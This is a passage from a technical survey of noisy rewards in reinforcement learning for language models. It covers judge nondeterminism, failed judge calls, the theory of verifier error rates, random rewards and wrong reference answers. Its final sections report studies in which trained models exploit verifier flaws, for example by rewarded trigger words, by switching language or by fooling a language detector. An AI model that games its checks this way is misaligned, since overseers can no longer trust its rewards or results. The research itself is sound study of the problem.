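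Rounding can make a language model produce different text from the same prompt, even if it always picks the most likely token. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The batch size changes with the traffic from other users, so the last digits of the token probabilities change too. If two tokens are nearly tied for most likely, the model may pick a different one, and all later tokens then build on a different text.

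When the lab multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. This showed that the differences between replies do not come from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. The lab then rewrote the relevant GPU programs, called kernels, to add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. With the new kernels, the server took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, or 42 seconds after the kernel for one of the steps was improved.

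SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, has adopted these kernels (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025), but they remain a poor fit for busy servers. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable reply slowed a batch of 11 by 56%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, besides batch size, the number and type of GPUs also change replies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still listed judges among the systems that wrongly rely on temperature 0 for repeatability.

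Numerical variation affects a judge most when its decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge that assigns about equal probability to "7" and "8" is therefore the most likely to change its grade.

Hosted judges differ widely in how consistently they score the same text. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had three judges score each text five times at temperature 0. On a ten-point scale, the variance of the repeated scores was 0 for Gemini-3-Flash, between 0.15 and 0.67 for Qwen3.5-Plus, and between 0.26 and 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, depending on the kind of text.

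Even a perfectly repeatable judge loses information at temperature 0. A judge that assigns probability 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "8" will always answer 7, although its sampled scores would average 7.4.

### Wording, scales and model updates

Zheng and colleagues used travel plans for groups of two to eight people, and also rewrote each plan in 55 ways that changed only the presentation. In one case, discussing the same travelers in a different order raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five different orders. For good and middling plans with eight travelers, the variance across rewrites was 2.6 times the variance across exact repeats.

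The wording of the grading instructions can also affect the grades. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade student essays, then paraphrased the instructions. The ranking of the judges from strictest to most lenient changed considerably in English but barely in Portuguese.

A coarse scale adds rounding errors. A judge that gives only whole points will give a 7 to both a page worth 6.6 and a page worth 7.4. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this loss as the share of pairs in a group that have equal rewards. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8 form six pairs, of which three are ties, so the tie rate is 50%.

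A provider can also replace the model behind a hosted judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian essays, and the average score shifted in every pair. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded 125 points higher than Nova Lite. One model became unavailable during the study. If an update shifts all scores equally between two training steps, GRPO cancels the shift by subtracting the group mean, but a PPO value model would keep predicting the old scores for a while.

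### When no score arrives

Calls to a hosted judge can fail before it grades anything, for example when a customer exceeds the provider's rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given time. In the logs of *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), rate limits blocked 739 attempts to grade medical answers, while 6,728 requests succeeded. The software retried through other servers, so every criterion still got a grade. Unreadable replies can be rare if the format is simple. Those logs contain none, and Sunkavalli had none in 110,571 calls that asked for a short JSON reply.

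If retries fail, many systems record the missing score as 0. OpenAI's graders do this when a judge's reply is not a number, and when a customer's Python code crashes or returns an invalid value. Bhattarai and colleagues do it when the judge's reply breaks the required format. This creates a false negative unless the output deserved a 0 anyway. If 2% of calls fail regardless of the output, an otherwise perfect verifier has a false negative rate of 2%.

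One failed call can have a large effect. If all eight rollouts in a group are right, every advantage should be zero. But if one of them gets a 0 because its call failed, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33, so GRPO gives that correct rollout an advantage of −2.65. *Code-A1* assigns a 0 if the call still fails after up to five attempts, and argues that this is safe because all samples in the group then have the same reward. The rewards are the same only if the failure affects the whole group or the other samples also deserved a 0.

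Some systems distinguish missing scores from real zeros. *QwenGyre* (2026), a framework for training agents on long tasks, retries a failed evaluation and, if time runs out, excludes the rollout from training. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, reports an incomplete software build as a setup failure instead of a reward of 0. OpenAI's interface has separate error flags for a judge's refusals, unreadable replies and server failures, so a customer can at least see why a score is 0.

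### Estimation, weights and residual noise

Zheng and colleagues split a judge's variance into parts for tasks in which one output has to satisfy several people. Let *u*ᵢ be how well the output serves person *i*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ the weight that person should have. The output deserves the reward Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ. The judge estimates each *u*ᵢ with an error δᵢ, and its implicit weights shift by ηᵢ. With residual noise ε, its score is

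score = Σ (*w*ᵢ + ηᵢ)(*u*ᵢ + δᵢ) + ε

The weights add up to 1, so the shifts add up to 0. If all the errors average zero, the three kinds are independent of one another, and so are the estimates for different people, the variance is

Var(score) = Σ *w*ᵢ² Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σ ηᵢ*u*ᵢ) + residual

The sum containing Var(δᵢ) comes from estimation errors, and the sum containing ηᵢ comes from shifting weights. The residual contains the variance of ε and a small contribution from the products ηᵢδᵢ.

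Suppose the bakery page rates 0.9 for how well it serves the owner and 0.3 for how well it serves a customer who uses a screen reader. With equal weights, it should score 0.60. If the judge's weights shift to 0.6 for the owner and 0.4 for the customer, the score becomes 0.66. If the page served both equally well, shifting the weights would not change the score. Shifts in the weights therefore matter most when an output serves some people much better than others.

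In the travel experiment with Gemini, shifting weights explained only 2 to 7% of the variance across rewrites, but they could affect individual plans more. With eight travelers, they moved the score by 14% of its standard deviation on average and by 38% at the 95th percentile.

Zheng and colleagues then built a reward that fixes the weights for each request in advance and rates each traveler's satisfaction separately. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this reward scored 7.07 for how well its plans served the group, compared with 6.50 when trained on a single overall score from the judge. The new reward also uses code for part of the grading, so the fixed weights may not account for the whole gain.

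The formula treats the shifts as random, but in the Gemini experiment they varied only between rewrites. Gemini gave the same text the same score every time, so scoring a plan again would not have revealed the error.

### Redrawn and fixed errors

If we score one output many times under the same conditions, the fixed error is the difference between the average score and the reward the output deserves. The redrawn error is the difference between any single score and that average. The table groups each source by the kind of error it mainly produces.

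| Source | Main kind | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent answer rejected | fixed | none |
| Brittle extraction | fixed | none |
| Incomplete or faulty tests | fixed | none |
| Flaky test | redrawn | fixed if it always gives the same result on the trainer's machine |
| Timeout | redrawn | fixed if the program is always too slow |
| Page inspected too early | redrawn | fixed if the page always loads too late |
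| Sampled verdict | redrawn | none |
| Batching at temperature 0 | redrawn | none |
| Wording and order | fixed | redrawn if the trainer varies them at each scoring |
| Coarse scale | fixed | smaller if the judge samples between neighboring scores |
| Hosted model replaced | fixed | changes at the next update |
| Rate limit or failed call | redrawn | fixed if the output is too long for the judge |
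| Unreadable judge reply | redrawn | fixed if the output always triggers it |
| Shifting weights | fixed for a repeatable judge | redrawn if the weights change between calls |

Write *R* for the reward that the output deserves, *b* for the fixed error and *e*ₖ for the redrawn error in scoring *k*. The average of *K* scores is

*R* + *b* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*_K)/*K*

If the redrawn errors are independent with variance σ², averaging *K* scores reduces that variance to σ²/*K*. Averaging does not reduce the fixed error *b*, which is the same in every score. Some sources contribute both kinds of error. For example, a flaky test that fails a correct program 5% of the time gives it an average score of 0.95, so averaging repeated runs reduces the randomness but leaves a fixed error of −0.05.

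In Sunkavalli's essay-scoring data, each judge graded every Brazilian essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. The error that changed from one grading to the next had a standard deviation of 43 points out of 1,000. Individual judges also consistently rated particular essays higher or lower than their general strictness would predict, with a standard deviation of 59 points. The combined standard deviation is 73 points for one score and 64 for the average of three, and averaging more repeats can't bring it below 59. These figures exclude errors that all 12 judges share, because comparing judges can't detect them.

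## Does random error only slow learning?

Suppose a pass-or-fail verifier has a fixed probability of rejecting any correct output and a fixed probability of accepting any wrong one, with independent errors across rollouts. If the verifier does better than chance, correct outputs still earn more reward on average. Rad and colleagues concluded that such noise changes how fast a model learns but not the final result. Other experiments only partly support this conclusion.

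### The sign of Youden's index

Let *p* be the policy's chance of writing a right output for some prompt. Write FNR and FPR for the false negative and false positive rates. The average rewards of right and wrong outputs, 1 − FNR and FPR, differ by Youden's index, *J* = 1 − FPR − FNR. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which leaves the difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the expected advantages therefore differ by

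E[*A* | right] − E[*A* | wrong] = *J*/σ, where σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)) and *q* = FPR + *Jp*

Here *q* is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts. Rad and colleagues turn this gap into a speed of learning. With η for the learning rate and *t* for the number of updates,

d*p*/d*t* = η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) comes from averaging the policy gradient over right and wrong outputs, and the other converts a change in the logit into a change in probability. Every factor except *J* is positive, so the policy improves if *J* is positive. If *J* is zero, the updates have no average direction. If *J* is negative, the verifier accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

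If *p* = 0.25, the false positive rate is 0.1 and the false negative rate is 0.3, then *J* = 0.6. The verifier accepts 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 of the outputs, the same share as a perfect verifier would, so the standard deviation is 0.433 with either verifier. The gap falls from 1/0.433 = 2.31 to 0.6/0.433 = 1.39, and learning is exactly 60% as fast as it would be with a perfect verifier.

At other pass rates the noise also changes σ, and the slowdown differs:

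| Pass rate *p* | Gap, clean | Gap, noisy | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.78 | 39% |
| 25% | 2.31 | 1.39 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.28 | 28% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.30 | 13% |

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a verifier with *J* = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. This estimate holds while σ stays about the same, but it is too low once the policy is nearly always right.

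The model is simplified in that it treats each prompt separately, although a real network uses the same weights for all of them. It also can't describe learning that starts at *p* = 0, because the speed there is zero however good the verifier is.

### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using eight rollouts per prompt and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They randomly flipped the unit test results, separately for each rollout, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems using unflipped results. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the problems on the first attempt.

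| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the theory puts it. Accuracy rose for every positive *J*, hardly moved at zero, and collapsed just below zero.

The size of the collapse is harder to explain. At a pass rate of 12.8%, the formula gives a run with *J* = −0.1 about a fifteenth of the clean run's speed, yet this run lost 12.6 points in the time the clean run took to gain 8. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers that hit the length limit. These answers automatically get a reward of 0, which adds false negatives and lowers the effective *J* further.

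After two passes through the data, the noisy runs were still behind the clean ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether both would end at the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic on this question.

### Small losses from heavy noise

The best-known evidence for robustness comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of the problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the model started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of rewards flipped (*J* = 0.2). Training collapsed at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from clean rewards and tolerated noise poorly.

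Another result in the same paper makes this less impressive. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model just for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the model began to reason in circles and run out of space. Most of the improvement from 5% therefore doesn't require rewarding correct answers. Rewarding them without noise raised the peak by another 5.6 points, and adding noise removed 3.8 of those points.

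Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar robustness in code. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset and tested it on 90 others. The reward was the share of unit tests passed. When they flipped all the test results for a prompt with some probability, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the 0.890 reached without flips for flip rates up to 20%, fell by 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The true losses could be larger, because the validation set was small and there were few repeats. At a flip rate of 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

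Both studies flipped the rewards of a whole group together. Lv and colleagues considered this the harsher test, because flipping single outputs would only make correct rewards sparser. For GRPO, whole-group flips seem to be the milder test. If every reward *r* in a group becomes 1 − *r*, the standard deviation σ doesn't change and every advantage changes sign. With a flip probability *f*, the expected advantage is (1 − 2*f*) times the clean one, and this factor equals *J* at any pass rate. Flipping single rollouts can also change σ and the order of the rollouts within the group. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with 10% flips, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with single-rollout flips, against 0.900 without noise. A second model showed the same order, although several of these settings had only one or two runs.

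### A gap that persists with more rollouts

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computing power can make up for noise. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, using 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt. They varied both error rates from 0 to 0.5 and decided at random, separately for each rollout, whether to flip the reward. More rollouts raised accuracy at every noise level but didn't remove the gap between noisy and clean training.

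An extra experiment, with a 30% rate for both kinds of error, is more encouraging. The larger model did better when trained with 64 rollouts and these errors than with 4 rollouts and no errors. So more computing power can make up for noise enough to beat a small clean run, but here it took 16 times as many rollouts.

The paper summarizes its results in a formula for accuracy, which is less reliable than the runs themselves. The formula adds 3.4 points for each doubling of rollouts at every noise level, so it would keep the gap between noise levels constant even if it closed in the data. For the larger model, the formula predicts the highest accuracy at a false positive rate of 30%, about 8.5 points above the accuracy with a perfect verifier. It also predicts that a false negative rate of 25%, with no false positives, raises accuracy by almost 8 points, although the paper concludes that false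 negatives steadily reduce accuracy. The formula probably predicts these gains because it is quadratic. If accuracy stays level under moderate noise and then drops sharply, a quadratic curve fitted to it will peak in the middle. Each setting also had only one run, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise caution about the predicted optimum.

They report that false negatives do more damage than false positives, whereas Rad and colleagues found the reverse at *J* = 0.3. The theory allows both. Compare a verifier whose only fault is a false positive rate of *a* with one whose only fault is a false negative rate of *a*. Both have *J* = 1 − *a*, but their reward variances differ by

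σ²(false positives) − σ²(false negatives) = *Ja*(1 − 2*p*)

False positives produce the larger σ and slow GRPO more when the pass rate is below 50%, and false negatives do so when it is above 50%. Rad and colleagues' model solved about an eighth of its problems, while the larger GSM8K model solved more than half. In the formula fitted to the smaller GSM8K model, whose clean accuracy was between 40% and 53%, false positives do more harm. This explanation is inferred from the equations, and single runs support it only weakly.

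### Can both sides be right?

Both sides can be right if noise costs little early in training and a great deal near the end. Write *u* = 1 − *p* for the remaining error. Late in training, Rad and colleagues' equation gives

- *u* ≈ 4/(η²*t*²) with clean rewards
- *u* ≈ 4/(η²*Jt*²) with false positives only
- *u* ≈ √(FNR(1 − FNR))/(η*Jt*) with any false negatives

With clean rewards, σ shrinks toward zero as the policy approaches perfect accuracy. GRPO divides by σ, so it enlarges the signal from the few remaining failures. False negatives prevent this by keeping σ above zero, because even a policy that is always right receives a mix of 1s and 0s. The remaining error then falls as 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*².

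The table shows how training time grows for a prompt that starts at a pass rate of 25%. The times come from solving the equation and are in multiples of 1/η. Both noisy verifiers have *J* = 0.6.

| Pass rate reached | Clean | FPR 0.4, FNR 0 | FPR 0.1, FNR 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 11 | 15 |
| 99% | 22 | 30 | 88 |
| 99.9% | 65 | 86 | 780 |

With false negatives, reaching 90% takes about twice as long as with clean rewards, but reaching 99.9% takes 12 times as long. In theory, noisy and clean training reach the same end point, but a run with a fixed budget might stop before the gap between them closes. A persistent gap would then be consistent with "rate, not fate". This too is an inference, because none of the experiments above ran long enough to distinguish a gap that closes slowly from one that never closes.

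Dr. GRPO removes the division by σ, but this doesn't solve the problem. The same noise then slows learning by a factor of 1/*J*, or 1.67, and this factor is constant only because the remaining error falls as 1/*t* even with clean rewards. At the same learning rate, Dr. GRPO would need 113 units of time to reach 99% with clean rewards and 188 with the noisy ones.

The GSM8K study also differs from the theory's assumptions because it added rollouts, while the theory measures time in updates. Extra rollouts make each update more accurate, but they don't replace the extra updates that noise requires. Mitsuhashi and colleagues saw that noisy runs took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy, but they did not explore that trade-off.

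They also used a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the original model. Rad and colleagues show that such a penalty does change the end point. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty pull equally hard, and a smaller *J* weakens only the reward's pull. In their equation, the penalty subtracts β times the difference between the policy's current and original logits. If β is a tenth of η, a prompt that starts at 25% settles at about 89% with clean rewards and at about 76% with error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and further training would not close that gap.

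### Gains from random rewards

When rewards are coin tosses, *J* is zero and the theory predicts no learning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless found that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

They attribute the gain to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.60 to 0.72, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. They argue that this favors whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing Python code that it never runs, and these answers are correct more often than its other answers. Random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which don't tend to answer this way.

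Later work disputes almost every part of this account. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training with and without clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without it and sometimes fell with it. They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although without clipping its training broke down around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way.

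Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by the strength of the model. If *n* of *G* rollouts are right, correct rewards give those *n* rollouts a total advantage of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. Random rewards give them a total of zero on average, whatever *n* is. The right rollouts therefore lose *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G* on average, which is small when nearly all rollouts are right. This explains why strong models suffer less from random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they gain.

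A different explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to MATH-500 problems in Qwen's training data, which random rewards help the model recall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall. Chen and colleagues doubt that contamination is enough to explain the gains, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve even though it may also be contaminated. Measurement error may also account for some of the gains, since a starting score that is too low makes any gain look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* in their comparison of papers' reported scores with official or standardized ones.

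The cause remains unsettled, but there is more agreement on how to interpret such gains. In its ICML summary, *Spurious Rewards* says that random rewards can improve benchmark scores without teaching new reasoning skills, and recommends testing several model families and including random rewards as a control. This advice also applies to studies of noise, because if a model gains 21 points from random rewards, a small drop in its score with 40% noise shows little about how well it learns from a noisy verifier.

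### Wrong reference answers

In all these experiments with flipped rewards, the trainer draws the error afresh each time, whereas a wrong reference answer produces the same error every time. Suppose the policy solves a problem in 25% of its rollouts and gives the reference's wrong answer in another 10%. The checker rejects every right output, so the false negative rate is 1. It accepts 10 of every 75 wrong outputs, so the false positive rate is 0.13. For this prompt *J* = −0.13, and training teaches the policy the wrong answer.

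Error rates averaged over the data hide the effect of wrong references. If 20% of prompts have a wrong reference and the rest are graded perfectly, the overall error rates give *J* = 0.77. Random noise with the same *J* would still move every prompt in the right direction, but the wrong references move a fifth of the prompts in the wrong direction. Repeating the data does not correct this.

A wrong reference answer has no such effect if the policy never produces it, because every rollout then gets a reward of 0 and the group provides no learning signal. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* bases its analysis on this principle that a label influences training only if the policy can produce a matching output.

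Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a second claim from *Spurious Rewards*, that training on entirely wrong answers lowers the MATH-500 score by less than 5% compared with training on correct ones. The supposedly wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, and 8 of the 20 they checked were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a judge and manual review to remove 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

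Training on the cleaned set of wrong answers gave lower accuracy than training on correct answers, by 9.0% on MATH-500 and by 8.5 to 10.0% on two sets of competition problems. Training on these wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box. But the average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers, because the references were mistakes that the model already tended to make. Smaller shares of wrong answers reduced accuracy less, starting at 1.5% when a tenth of the references were wrong.

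Using random numbers as references did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8% below where it started. Since a policy rarely writes a particular random number, most groups should have given no learning signal. One possible reason for the damage is that GRPO divides by σ. If one rollout in a group of 16 happens to match, its advantage is 3.87, so these rare matches produce very large updates.

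Zhu and Kang say their results refute the claim that this kind of training is robust to noise. Their evidence is strong for wrong references. But contaminated labels can't explain the gains from coin-toss rewards, which use no labels, or the results of Lv and colleagues, who flipped the output of a working checker. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers are usually deterministic, so the random flips in that study are a poor model of checker errors.

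Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people, using BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 sampled training examples, then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy on a separately corrected test set was 5.7 to 12.1% lower when the models were trained on the originals.

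## What happens when the errors follow a pattern the model can learn?

A wrong reference answer misleads the policy on one prompt, but some errors follow a rule that holds on every prompt. For example, the bakery page's alt-text check always accepts "photo" as a description. A policy that sometimes writes "photo" earns the 0.2 each time, and can learn to always use it as the description. This error is systematic because it depends on a feature of the output. Its rate changes during training as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it, while the rate of a random error stays the same because there is no pattern to learn.

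### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors of both kinds to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to calculate sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, using four rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier. The table shows the models' accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

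| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
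| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind that of clean training but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but levels off at a lower level than in clean training, and in a collapse it falls. A delay can be hard to tell from a plateau. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers at random, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps, which were too few to tell whether it would have caught up. The plateaus also reflect less improvement than they seem to, because lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised the untrained Qwen model from 20.6% to 53.3%.

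Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so its false negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. The policy must have a way to avoid the error, so it would learn nothing in a subject area where the verifier rejected every answer.

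Systematic false positives were worse. With the 10% tolerance, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then received a reward of 1, so most groups had identical rewards and provided no learning signal, and learning stalled.

### Why "Certainly" led to a plateau and "python" to collapse

The rules that reward "Certainly" and "python" are equally wrong, since each accepts any output that contains its word. Their effects differ because of what else the policy writes along with the word. Outputs with "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Outputs with "python" contained code that the model could not run, followed by an invented result. In one example, the model gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced a behavior that produces wrong answers.

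Egashira and colleagues measure this link with the conditional advantage of a pattern *t*:

*C*(*t*) = (1/|*S*ₜ|) Σ *A*\*(*y*)

Here *S*ₜ is the set of outputs that contain the pattern, |*S*ₜ| is the number of outputs in it, and the sum is over those outputs. *A*\*(*y*) is the advantage that output *y* would have if the oracle had scored its group. Suppose two of four rollouts are right. The right ones then have an oracle advantage of 1, and the wrong ones have −1. If the pattern appears in both right rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If it appears in both wrong rollouts and one right one, its conditional advantage is −0.33.

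To test the idea, they trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

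Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even if they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct reasoning. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common and tended to disappear if they were rare. One model earned rewards for "reason step by" and ended up repeating the prompt without answering. Another could have earned rewards for "let me verify" but learned to solve the problems without that phrase.

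A verifier error has no effect if the policy never triggers it. A Qwen2.5 model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, and it learned about as well as with a perfect verifier. Length rules were also hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any output within a certain length range, learning was only delayed in most runs.

The undeserved reward must also be reliable for training to collapse fully. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and training was close to normal, probably because a right answer always earns 1, while a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average. If the trigger always works, a wrong answer containing it earns as much as a right one and is easier to write.

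The main outcomes were the same across three random seeds, with Dr. GRPO, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All of these runs used the same arithmetic task.

### A lower error rate can do more damage

The 10% tolerance accepts errors in both directions. If the right answer is 100, it accepts anything from 90 to 110. Egashira and colleagues also tested one-sided tolerances, such as 100 to 110. These accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse models, especially with OLMo.

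A one-sided rule may push the model to overestimate or underestimate. In the example, the right answer is 100 and the model's small errors fall equally on both sides of its target. The model does best under the two-sided rule by aiming at 100, but its safest target under the one-sided rule is 105.

This is a problem for anyone who chooses a verifier by its average error rate. On a fixed sample of the untrained model's outputs, the one-sided tolerance would look better than the two-sided one. The "python" rule would look better than a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random, because few early outputs contain the word. After training, Qwen's accuracy was 0.6% with the "python" rule and 82.2% with the random verifier. Youden's index doesn't reveal the problem either, because it can't be negative for a verifier that accepts every right answer.

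A trainer therefore needs to know which wrong outputs the verifier accepts, how often the policy already writes them, and whether they tend to occur alongside good or bad work. Conditional advantage measures the last of these, but computing it requires oracle scores for at least a sample of outputs.

### Occasional oracle scoring

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether using the perfect verifier on occasional steps could keep training from stalling or collapsing. For the errors that caused plateaus, using it once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With the "python" rule, using it once every 10 steps only slowed the collapse slightly, but using it every second step prevented the collapse.

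In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The flawed verifier then gave every rollout a reward of 1, so the training steps that used it had no effect, and the policy learned only from the oracle steps. When one step in 10 used the oracle, most of the computation in the other nine was eventually wasted.

### Test suites with real gaps

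Planted errors may be easier to exploit than errors in the rewards people actually use. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. MBPP has about 3 tests per problem, and a later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and another with only the extra tests. Everything else was the same: 250 problems, GRPO with eight rollouts, 400 steps and five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before collecting the results.

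With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. When both groups were graded with the extra tests on held-out problems, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper 95% confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. The extra reward therefore didn't reflect extra skill, but it did little measurable harm.

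However, accuracy rose only slightly in both groups, by less than 3 points on held-out MBPP problems and less than 2 on HumanEval+, the other test set. A loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and a half of those gains, so the results don't rule out that the gaps in the tests kept the model from learning a sizable part of what it could have.

Zhang could predict where false positives would occur. Before training, he sampled 16 programs per problem from the original model and measured how often a program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded rollouts during training. On problems with known gaps, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

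Problems with the extra tests caused some of those failures. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. In other cases, an extra test was faulty, used an invalid input or timed out. Under earlier, less refined versions of Zhang's audit rules, the confirmed share of wrong programs was 68.8%, then 59.9%.

Training didn't make the policy better at finding the gaps. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong output. Models from two other families, with 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, gave similar results, and so did runs of 800 steps. The evidence from the longer runs is weaker for the smaller model, because the analysis would have missed a rise of 4 percentage points more often than not.

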